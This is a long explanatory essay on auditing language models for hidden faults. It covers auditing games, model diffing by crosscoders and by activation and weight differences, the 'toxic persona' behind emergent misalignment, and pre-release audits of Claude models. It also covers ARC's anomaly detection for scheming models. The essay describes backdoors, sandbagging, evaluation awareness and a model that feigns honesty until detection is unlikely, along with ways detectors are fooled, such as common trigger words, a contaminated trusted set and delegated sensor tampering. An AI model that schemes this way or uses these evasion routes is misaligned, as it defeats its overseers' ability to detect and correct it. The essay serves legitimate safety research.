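Petri's own reports clearly identified only one saboteur. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but those cases were lost in averages and summaries of thousands of transcripts, just as a change in one quantity is lost in a sum over many. The auditor found many of these cases by reading the transcripts that scored highest for bizarre behaviour. That score doesn't require anyone to name a fault, although the auditor did know that the game was about sabotage.

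When a model's faults arise naturally, no one has a complete list to check an audit against. In its post on auditing agents, Anthropic expresses the resulting worry as a question, "Did our audit catch everything?" Auditing games, in which the faults are planted, don't fully avoid this problem. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did not remove the faults that Llama 3.3 already had, so an agent that finds one of those instead of the planted one has found a real fault, but its run still counts as a failure.

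When the correct answer isn't known, researchers can still check whether a finding behaves as expected. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, but didn't say so, in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic generally lowered the measured rate, and steering the model towards awareness of testing raised it. These checks support the claim that the natural language autoencoder detects something related to awareness of testing, but they can't establish how often that awareness occurs. They also require researchers to have already thought of measuring it.

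Success rates from auditing games are hard to apply to natural faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than faults that develop gradually in ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted sandbagging may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident, because a model that reasons openly about its strategy could reveal it.

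In practice, an audit usually ends when the time or money runs out. Stopping once further work finds nothing new might be a better rule, but it fails if every attempt misses the same thing. AuditBench agents with only ordinary chat rarely discovered that one model gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, and none of the white-box tools helped. Agents that could make the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model, found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The generated users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour. An auditor without this tool could have repeated the other tests for weeks and concluded from the lack of new findings that the audit was complete.

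Comparing independent audits can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 of them are the same. The first team found 60% of the second team's faults. If it found the same share of all faults, there are about 12/0.6 = 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so about four are left. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the teams' findings are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. Teams with similar tools and ideas will tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate too low. If both teams find the same ten faults, the estimate is that none remain, even if there are many that neither team can detect.

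Problems can also remain after researchers fix what an audit finds. A project proposal on Manifund, a research funding site, compares alignment research to whack-a-mole, with researchers patching one set of behaviours and then facing the next.

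## Comparing a model's internals before and after training

A model's developer can use an earlier version of the model, called a checkpoint, as a baseline and look for what changed between the two versions, without having to describe a fault in advance. An auditor who has only the finished model lacks this baseline and must judge what is odd about the model without it.

This comparison, known as model diffing, can catch the retrained vault model that relies on a guard's signature, a case input detectors are certain to miss. On a normal day, the model's inputs and outputs are the same as before retraining, but its activations may differ. Model diffing should also be easier than explaining either version from scratch. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning takes far less computation than the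 original training, so its effects should be limited in scope.

### Comparing dictionary items

The simplest method applies one sparse autoencoder to both versions of the model. Researchers run the same prompts through both versions, average each dictionary item's activation, and rank the items by how much that average changed. The method requires the autoencoder to reconstruct both sets of activations about equally well, and a concept missing from its dictionary cannot appear in the ranking.

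A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both models at once. For each input *x* it computes a single list of item strengths *f*ⱼ(*x*), from which it reconstructs the activations of the original (base) model and of the version fine-tuned for chat:

*h*_base(*x*) ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼ,base + *b*_base

*h*_chat(*x*) ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼ,chat + *b*_chat

Here *b*_base and *b*_chat are constants. Each item has two vectors, one per model, and if only the chat model uses an item, its base vector should shrink to zero. Researchers compare the lengths of the two vectors:

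Δⱼ = ½ [ 1 + (‖*d*ⱼ,chat‖ − ‖*d*ⱼ,base‖) / max(‖*d*ⱼ,chat‖, ‖*d*ⱼ,base‖) ]

If an item's vectors have lengths of 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, Δ is 1 and the item looks new. With lengths of 2 and 1.9, Δ is 0.525 and the item counts as shared.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a standard crosscoder, which classified 3,176 items as belonging only to the chat model. They then calculated what multiple of each item best fitted each model's activations, and found that most of the 3,176 were present in both models. Training a standard crosscoder penalises the length of every vector, which can shrink an item's base vector to zero even though the base model makes some use of the concept. The crosscoder can also represent the base model's version of the concept with a combination of other items. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest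 items in each batch, with no penalty on length, largely avoided these errors.

The crosscoder's genuine chat items included one for false statements by the user, one for questions about the model's own feelings, and several for different reasons to refuse a request. But the crosscoder did not capture the whole change. The researchers added its items to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 59% of the gap between the predictions those layers made from the unmodified base activations and the chat model's own predictions. Over full answers, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the items did.

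### Reading activation differences on unrelated text

A second method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations:

δⱼ = average over texts of [ *h*ⱼ,after − *h*ⱼ,before ]

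They turned these vectors into words in two ways. First, they inserted the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. Second, they added a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it answered an ordinary question. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. For this model, the ten most likely tokens from the first method included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they used the second method and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

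The researchers gave this material to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Training had taught each model false facts, bad advice, a preference for cats or a secret word. With the activation differences and five exchanges with each model, the agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the differences did so for 39%, with 50 exchanges. However, all 33 models had gone through narrow fine-tuning, so the 91% doesn't measure how often an agent would report a change in a model that had none.

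The method probably works because of overfitting. If every fine-tuning text shares a theme, the model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time, even on a random web page. In all three models tested, removing the difference worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data, and in two of them it also improved predictions of ordinary text.

The traces faded when the researchers mixed in unrelated text. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2 out of 5. Broad training for chat also left little or no trace. This supports the suspicion that faults planted for auditing games are easier to find than natural ones. Averaging over random web pages also works best for changes that are always active. For example, a vault model that relies on a guard's signature only when it reads a guard's log might show no difference on the first five tokens of a recipe.

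### Reading the weight difference

Fine-tuning changes the weights whether or not anyone has an input that activates the new behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from this fact. For a matrix of weights *W* that turns activations *a* into an output *Wa*, the change is

Δ*W* = *W*_after − *W*_before = Σᵢ σᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ

The sum is the singular value decomposition, which splits the change into separate parts. Part *i* responds to the direction *v*ᵢ in the input and adds to the output along the direction *u*ᵢ, with strength σᵢ. If σ₁ is 5 and the other strengths are all below 0.1, almost everything that fine-tuning added to this layer's output lies along *u*₁.

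Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between any token's activations and each direction. A new input raises an alarm if any token's similarity falls outside the recorded range, which then widens to include it. A second input with the same trigger could therefore pass, so someone has to investigate the first alarm.

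Among *n* ordinary inputs from the same distribution, the latest has a 1 in *n* chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low, so with *t* directions the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 inputs. In practice the rate can be much lower, because one input may set several records at once.

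The tests covered models with planted backdoors and models whose developers had tried to make them forget a subject. For the second group, the detector had to flag questions about that subject.

| What fine-tuning had done | Share of cases flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Planted a backdoor by a small update (four types of trigger) | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Planted a backdoor by a small update (several triggers at once) | 67% | 0.2% |
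| Planted a backdoor by changing all the weights (three types) | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Planted a backdoor through poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Removed knowledge of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Removed hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Suppressed harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their backdoor detection rates as 93% to 100%, which leaves out one model at 67%. They think the detector did worse on that model because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal range was already wide. Detection was much better with different words, but an attacker could choose common ones.

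The weight difference narrows the search by showing which directions to monitor. On the five models with poisoned feedback, a detector that measured only the overall size of the activation difference caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at a 2% false alarm rate. The weight-based detector caught at least 98.7% of them on every model. Like the chi-square test, the overall-size detector loses power when only a few directions matter. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the finished weights without subtracting the earlier ones. Detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others, so reliable detection depends largely on that subtraction.

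The same directions can also be used for an open-ended audit. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe what the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction had in common. Some descriptions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and many of those for Qwen 2.5 concerned emojis. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emojis in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models. This kind of audit can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

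### The toxic persona

Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's best-known before-and-after comparison, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million dictionary items by how much their activity rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour.

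The most effective item had the tenth-largest increase in activity. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study.

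Wang and colleagues had not specified a persona in advance, or the sarcasm that several of the other nine items represented. But they already knew about the misbehaviour, and they chose the ten items using prompts that elicited it and a grader that recognised it. When they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcasm items were still among the top 100, few enough for a person to read through. Finding out which of the 100 caused harm would still have required a test for harm, and they do not know how well that step would work without one.

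The item was also useful beyond the original problem. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

### Audits before release

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a checkpoint from later in training, checked that it also worked on other checkpoints, and used it to compare an early checkpoint with the final model. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the ten features whose activity had risen most included several for fake or fictional content. In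 one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being in a test could not explain the increase.

This was less surprising than the toxic persona. During training, the model had become more likely to remark that a scenario looked like a test, and the final version did so in more than 80% of one set of scenarios. So Anthropic would have had reason to study the subject even without looking inside the model.

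The researchers suppressed some of the items identified in the comparison, along with related vectors, in 100 scenarios where the model normally never misbehaved. This raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8–9%, while suppressing ten random items left it at zero. Behavioural tests had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Even with these items suppressed, though, it did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time.

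Anthropic also compared the models' outputs by exaggerating the change between two versions:

amplified logits = new logits + α (new logits − old logits)

If training has raised a word's logit from 1 to 2, setting α to 1 raises it to 3, which makes rare new behaviours easier to see. The amplified model recognised tests more often and was blunter with users. Anthropic thinks the bluntness was probably a by-product of training the model to flatter less. Nobody had to name bluntness beforehand to find it, but it was visible in the model's replies.

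Later audits have looked for some of these things by name. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, lists dictionary items with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The final judgement still depends heavily on behaviour. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It also discussed this reason in a risk report in August 2026.

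### Choosing which differences to investigate

Training changes a great many things, and most of them are harmless. These are the items whose activity rose most in three of the scenario sets from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit:

| Rank | General temptations | Blackmail | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake or suspicious content | Machine-generated text | Sexual role-play |
| 2 | Cautious refusals | Rationalism and AI safety | Requests for harmful instructions |
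| 3 | Fragments of words | Formatting of formal text | Fake or suspicious content |
| 4 | Document formatting | Sexual role-play | Colons in JSON data |
| 5 | Requests for harmful instructions | Fake or suspicious content | Conversational and narrative text |

An AI system wrote most of the labels, and people rewrote those for items that interested them. The investigators followed up four items connected with fakes, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety. They left out sexual role-play, although it ranked first for financial crime and fourth for blackmail. This choice was sensible because they had other evidence about tests, but it depended on what they already suspected. The card reports that the comparison surfaced no items for deception or secrecy, but says this does not rule deception out.

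An important item can also have a label that makes it look dull. The ten items that most strongly controlled GPT-4o's misbehaviour included one for understatement, which ranked 249th for increased activity, and one for first-person narrative, which ranked 573rd. An auditor reading down the list would have had little reason to investigate either. Wang and colleagues noticed them only because they could test each item against a known fault.

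*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) took the 200 items that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most in each subject area, then selected among them by hand. It gave priority to labels about harmful content, manipulation, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and sarcasm. Sarcasm had become a selection criterion within a year of being a surprise finding in 2025. This is a good way to find the same mechanism again, but a new one with an unfamiliar label would have a lower priority.

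Ranking items by average change can also miss large changes that occur on few inputs. Suppose one item's activity rises from 0 to 50 on one input in 10,000, which raises its average by 0.005. A formatting item that rises by 0.1 on every input has an average change 20 times as large. The first item would rank far below the second, even though it might be the only sign of a backdoor.

### Mechanisms that were already there

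Comparing a model with an earlier version can reveal only what training changed. If the vault model learned to rely on photographs in its original training, both versions will rely on them on the night of the theft, and subtracting one from the other won't reveal that reliance. The comparison will also miss any other fault already present in the trusted version.

A mechanism can also take over without any further training. GPT-4o's toxic persona item is strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, so such a prompt may activate a different mechanism in the original model. Comparing two copies of the model would reveal nothing, because their weights are identical, but a detector that compares the new input with trusted inputs might still detect the change.

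Much of fine-tuning seems to lie between these cases, because it mostly strengthens or redirects abilities the model already has. Minder, Dumas and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that is new to the chat model from an old one that has become active in different circumstances. Anthropic suspects that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already recognise tests near the start of its later training, and that this recognition then became more prominent. The comparison detected the increase, but if the recognition had been at full strength in the early checkpoint, the items for fake and fictional content might not have appeared among the top ten.

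## Choosing the baseline: hidden faults in trusted data and harmless novelty

A detector that compares new inputs with a trusted baseline misses any fault already in that baseline. It can also raise false alarms if the baseline covers too few situations. If nobody tried to rob the vault on any trusted day, the first successful defence against a robber may look as unusual as a theft.

Collecting more varied data helps with harmless novelty but makes hidden faults in the trusted data more likely. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, later explained the weak points of its plans in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He thinks it is probably impossible to build a training set that is diverse enough and contains no misbehaviour by the model.

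### Bad examples in the trusted set

Keenan and colleagues measured how much contamination of the trusted set harms their detector, which checks whether the losses on new and trusted inputs respond alike to changes in a model's parameters. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor triggered by a pattern blended into the image. In one test they added images with this trigger to the trusted set, and in another they added images with a different attack's trigger. The table gives the AUROC for each of the detector's three scoring rules.

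| Contamination of the trusted set | Mean correlation | Best class, correlation | Best class, concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

Images with the other trigger made almost no difference, because the model processes them by a different mechanism. Images with the same trigger did more harm. Under the second rule, the chance that a backdoored image looks more normal than a clean one rose from 0.3% to about 12%.

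Averaging a new image's correlation over the whole trusted set limits the effect of any backdoored images in that set. Suppose two clean images have a correlation of 0.6, a clean and a backdoored image 0.2, and two backdoored images 0.9. With a clean trusted set, a new backdoored image scores 0.2 and a new clean one 0.6. If 5% of the set is backdoored, the scores become 0.235 and 0.58, still far apart. A detector that looks only at the ten nearest trusted images lacks this protection. In a trusted set of 2,500 images, 5% is 125, so all ten neighbours of a backdoored image could be backdoored too.

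Keenan and colleagues conclude that their method still works when the trusted set has realistic levels of impurity. They tested this on one image model with one backdoor, and at least 95% of the trusted set was free of that backdoor in every test.

### A model that behaves well only to survive training

A scheming model can contaminate the whole trusted set. It has a goal its developers did not intend, and it behaves well in training only because misbehaviour would lead them to correct it. Its outputs in the trusted set are all good, but they all come from the mechanism the developers most want to detect.

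In the Alignment Research Center's original post on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano imagines a video predictor whose real goal is to increase the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately in training because it concludes that it has to do so to survive, but after its release it gives a deliberately wrong prediction to help a robot rebellion. Christiano hoped that a detector could distinguish this prediction from the ones in training, even though both involve the same parts of the model. The training predictions vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas the prediction during the rebellion differs because the model has changed its strategy.

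Matolcsi doubts that a scheming model's betrayal has an unusual cause, because such a model always takes whatever action is most useful for gaining power in the long term. It behaves well in training and later turns on people for this same reason.

A small causal model shows what divides them. Suppose the vault model has a hidden goal that a theft would serve. Let *c* be 1 if it expects the cameras to show a diamond and 0 if it expects them to show an empty pedestal. Let *t* be 1 if it expects people to catch a false prediction and 0 if it doesn't. When *t* is 1, it predicts what it expects. When *t* is 0, it always predicts a diamond, so that no guard comes to look. Its prediction is

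*y* = *tc* + (1 − *t*)

On trusted days *t* is always 1, and *c* is 1 on 90% of them. The average of *y* is therefore 0.9, and all its variation comes from *c*. One night the model expects the pedestal to be empty and a false prediction to go undetected, so *c* and *t* are both 0 and *y* is 1, only 0.1 above average. But the change in *c* alone would have put *y* 0.9 below average, and the change in *t* added 1. A detector that separates the two contributions should raise an alarm, as Christiano hoped.

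Now add the calculation that determines *t*. Suppose a successful false prediction is worth 3 to the model's goal, getting caught costs 10, and an honest prediction is worth 0. If *q* is the probability of getting caught, a false prediction is worth

3(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 3 − 13*q*

This is positive only if *q* is below about 0.23. On trusted days *q* is never below 0.5, so honesty is always better. On the night of the theft *q* is 0.1, and a false prediction is worth 1.7. As Matolcsi argues, the rule "give the answer that best serves the goal" explains both the false prediction and every trusted one.

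So two explanations fit the trusted data perfectly. The first is that the model predicted what it expected because *t* was always 1. The second includes the calculation and holds for any value of *t*. Only the first fails on the night of the theft, and the trusted data are no reason to prefer it. ARC's ε algorithm would still raise an alarm if it can use the first explanation, because it evaluates each input using the least favourable explanation that covers nearly all the trusted data.

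Filan (2023) put a similar case to Xu, in which a model plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. On day 50 it is only carrying out its usual plan. Xu replied that the date was before day 50 throughout training, so the detector should raise an alarm when that changes. This answers Matolcsi's objection only if the detector treats a change in anything constant on trusted data as suspicious, even a harmless change such as a new year's date.

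Even this rule can fail if the model has misbehaved before. Matolcsi points out that a scheming model may already have done small harmful things in training that nobody noticed. Suppose the vault model made undetected false predictions on 3 of 1,000 trusted days. The explanation that assumes honesty then covers 99.7% of the data. That is enough with ε = 0.01, so the algorithm still flags the theft. But with ε = 0.001, every acceptable explanation has to include the dishonest predictions, and the algorithm misses the theft.

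The detector that Keenan and colleagues built may do worse on such a model. If the model calculates what serves its goal on every input, damaging that calculation could affect its losses both on trusted days and on the night of the theft. The losses would then be correlated, and the theft would look normal. Their experiments don't settle this, because they mostly used planted backdoors. An attacker trains a backdoored model on examples of the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model might not misbehave until after its release.

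Xu suggested getting a cleaner baseline from a network with random weights. Such a network cannot carry out a coherent plan to deceive the sensors, so if the diamond appears on camera while the network is in charge, the diamond is really there. Developers could then check at each later stage of training whether the diamond appears for the same reason as before, though Xu admitted to not quite knowing how this would work. However, a capable model should protect the diamond in ways that a random network never does, so the reason the diamond appears will change even if nothing is wrong.

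### Harmless actions for new reasons

Christiano noted early on that a detector could "work too well". In his example, a diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contains no attempted thefts, the detector may flag the defence as readily as the tampering.

In a more extreme example from Matolcsi, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. The owner would be delighted, but it is hard to say whether the diamond stayed there for the usual reason. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "usual" could include this battle but exclude camera tampering.

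Researchers at ARC agreed that there would be some false alarms of this kind. Matolcsi expected them to happen constantly, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others expected them only in stranger situations. As Matolcsi says, it is hard to know whether this is a real disagreement without a working algorithm. In a reply to the posts, an ARC researcher listed false positives among the objections that seemed most important.

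Xu's answer is to be strict about only part of the causal chain. The diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, because it is there, but anything may explain why it is there, including a new wall, a battle of nanobots or a game of chess against the devil (Filan's example). It is hard to build a detector that divides the chain at the diamond and not somewhere else.

### Telling a new defence from tampering

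ARC's first proposal is to use the agreement between two sensors, such as the camera and the scales, to find the common cause of their readings on trusted days. This cause is the diamond, and the proposal would allow anything that acts through it.

ARC adds a condition to the ε algorithm. The explanation must account for nearly all the trusted data and, on the new input, for the camera reading and the weight separately. The algorithm then searches for such an explanation that doesn't account for the agreement between the camera reading and the weight.

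Suppose a new kind of wall stops a robber. Without the wall the diamond would be gone, so any explanation of either reading has to include the wall, and it then implies that the diamond is in the vault. The explanation also has to include the link from the diamond to both readings, because that link explains why they agree on trusted days. Together, the diamond's presence and this link imply that the readings agree, so the algorithm raises no alarm.

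Suppose the thief again leaves a photograph for the camera and a lump of glass for the scales. The explanation of the trusted data has to include each trick, but it can ignore the possibility that they happen together. If each sensor wrongly indicates a diamond on one trusted day in 1,000, and these errors are independent, both do so on only one day in a million. Ignoring that combination hardly affects how well the explanation fits the trusted data, but the explanation then can't account for both sensors indicating a diamond on the night of the theft, so the algorithm flags that night.

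In an example from Xu, an AI system can pull five levers at a cost of $1 each. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops a robber. The fourth and fifth each turn on one of two sensors. A search for the cheapest way to keep both sensors on would choose the last two levers, for $2. If the system also has to avoid an alarm, it must spend $3 on the wall.

Filan asked why the AI's intention to fool both sensors would not itself count as a common cause. Xu answered that the explanation would have to describe how the action affected each sensor, but found this part of the problem confusing. The result also depends on which sensors the owner chooses. If both readings pass through the same computer, their nearest common cause may be the computer's records rather than the diamond, so altering the records could count as normal. ARC mostly set the proposal aside in 2022, until it had a better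 account of explanations.

Improving sensors can also cause problems, because, as Filan pointed out, many good actions, such as making electronics more reliable, would change how sensors agree. Xu suggested making such changes slowly. For example, if the owner adds a sixth camera to five trusted ones, the detector doesn't use the new camera until the owner has collected a new trusted set with the first five. This works only if some of the old sensors stay reliable throughout each change.

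Matolcsi describes a later proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that readings stay consistent after tampering only because someone designed the tampering to be convincing, so removing part of it should make the readings inconsistent. Suppose a plan puts a photograph of the diamond in front of each of two cameras. If we remove one of these steps and ask the model to predict the result, one camera shows a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If an honest plan instead locks the door and calls a guard, removing a step might let the thief succeed, but the cameras would still agree about whether the diamond was there.

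A plan with 30 steps has more than a billion possible subsets, though Matolcsi expects an efficient search could avoid checking them all. Delegation is a harder problem. If an AI system hires people to tamper with both cameras, removing the step that hires them removes all the tampering, so no contradictory picture appears. ARC suggests watching for signs of such delegation, and Matolcsi thinks its researchers might remove parts of the explanation instead of physical steps, but nobody has worked out how to do this. An honest explanation also relies on facts such as the strength of gravity, and it isn't clear what the model should predict without them.

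The method can also flag an honest system. Suppose a thief tries to tamper with both cameras and the AI system protects them. If we remove half of its protective steps, the thief manages to tamper with only one camera. The pictures no longer match, so the method flags the system for tampering that the system actually prevented. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

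ARC also studies an easier problem, safe distillation, in which a trusted but slow model defines what is normal. Developers train a faster model to do the same tasks, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model does something that the slow one would not. This definition is clear in principle, and nobody has to judge whether something new, such as nanobots, counts as an anomaly. But the detector has to work about as quickly as the fast model, so it can't run the slow one every time. Running the slow model on a random sample would miss most rare failures. If 10 of a million outputs are bad, checking 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of finding any of them.

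ARC hoped to find parts of the fast model that correspond to parts of the slow one and use them to predict the slow model's answer. Matolcsi considers this hopeless in the worst case. For example, the slow model could be a program that works through every possible continuation of a chess game, and the fast one a neural network that plays well by recognising patterns. They often choose the same move, but they may have no matching parts that explain why.

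Safe distillation also defines an anomaly by the answer rather than the reason for it. If the slow model predicts only what the cameras will show, it will also predict an image of the diamond on the night of the theft, so the fast model's matching prediction will count as normal. The owner needs a slow model that can reliably detect whether the diamond is in the vault.

### Investigating the alarms

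Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions, ten of them for anomalous reasons. The detector catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal actions. It therefore catches nine anomalies and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million without the detector missing more faults. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 trusted, normal examples that raise no alarm. Those examples must be free of the faults the detector is supposed to catch.

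The 1% rate applies only to actions that resemble the baseline. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions are harmless but use new methods, and the detector flags 90% of those as well. That adds about 18,000 alarms. Raising the threshold enough to remove these alarms might also make the detector miss the real anomalies, because both kinds of action differ from the trusted data.

Someone then has to investigate, and reading the output is not enough because it looks right on the night of the theft. The investigator needs evidence that neither the thief nor the model could have faked, such as from a visit to the vault, before the system does anything irreversible. At 15 minutes per alarm, investigating the original 10,000 alarms would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

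A second detector could reduce the work. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about eight real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But a harmless new method might well set off both.

For a world that changes slowly, Xu proposes investigating each alarm and adding harmless mechanisms to a list of permitted ones. If the 18,000 extra alarms came from 50 new methods, 50 investigations might be enough, provided the detector could tell which alarms had the same cause. An experiment by Keenan and colleagues gives some evidence that this is possible. They planted two backdoors in one language model, and the two kinds of triggered input formed separate clusters according to how their losses varied.

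Christiano thought that flagging unusual cases might be enough to deal with a scheming model, since people could shut it down and retrain it on the flagged case. He noted that this would fail if a temporary shutdown itself caused a catastrophe, or if people couldn't judge the flagged case even with time to examine it. The nanobot battle could be an example of the second failure. If investigators wrongly approve a mechanism they don't understand, it becomes part of the baseline, and the detector won't flag it next time.

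## Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

Even with a perfect baseline, free of hidden faults and with examples of every harmless mechanism, a detector needs a calculation that finishes in a reasonable time and gives different results for normal and anomalous mechanisms. Such a calculation may not exist. Christiano explored this possibility in ARC's 2022 *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using an example from number theory.

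### Two reasons for passing the Fermat test

Trying every possible divisor is far too slow a way to find out whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. The Fermat test is much faster. To test a number *n*, pick a random whole number *a* below *n* and divide *a*ⁿ by *n*. The number passes if the remainder is *a*:

*a*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *n*)

Primes pass for every *a*, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 2¹⁵ divided by 15 leaves a remainder of 8, not 2, so 15 is not prime. But a few composite numbers, known as Carmichael numbers, also pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

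A number passes for every *a* if it has no repeated prime factor and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime factor *p*. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. For 561, the numbers 2, 10 and 16 all have to divide 560, and they do:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

To see why this is enough, take any *a* that is not a multiple of 11. By Fermat's little theorem, *a*¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Since 560 is a multiple of 10, *a*⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1, so *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If *a* is a multiple of 11, *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* both leave a remainder of 0. The same reasoning works for 3 and 17, so *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by 561.

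Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the test for different reasons, just as the cameras can show a diamond because it is there or because of a photograph. Random testing rarely turns up a Carmichael number, since there are only seven below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, but a search with extra conditions can easily find one. For example, if a computer searches for a multiple of 3 that is above 3 and always passes the test, every correct answer is a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI system that searches for plans after which the cameras show a diamond may settle on tampering if that satisfies its other requirements more easily.

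Christiano worries that the vault model could resemble the Fermat test, predicting the footage correctly without computing whether the diamond is there. Nobody could then extract an honest answer from it.

### A test that separates them

Primes and Carmichael numbers are in fact easy to tell apart. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that, modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1. A composite number with several different odd prime factors has others. These are the remainders when powers of 2 are divided by 561:

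| Power of 2 | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

Each power is the square of the one before. Modulo 561, squaring 67 gives 1, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560 (which is −1), so 561 cannot be prime.

A computer that runs the Fermat test on 561 by repeated squaring can pass through 263, 166, 67 and 1 on its way to 2⁵⁶¹ modulo 561. These intermediate values contain evidence that 561 is composite, but someone who doesn't know about square roots of 1 wouldn't recognize it.

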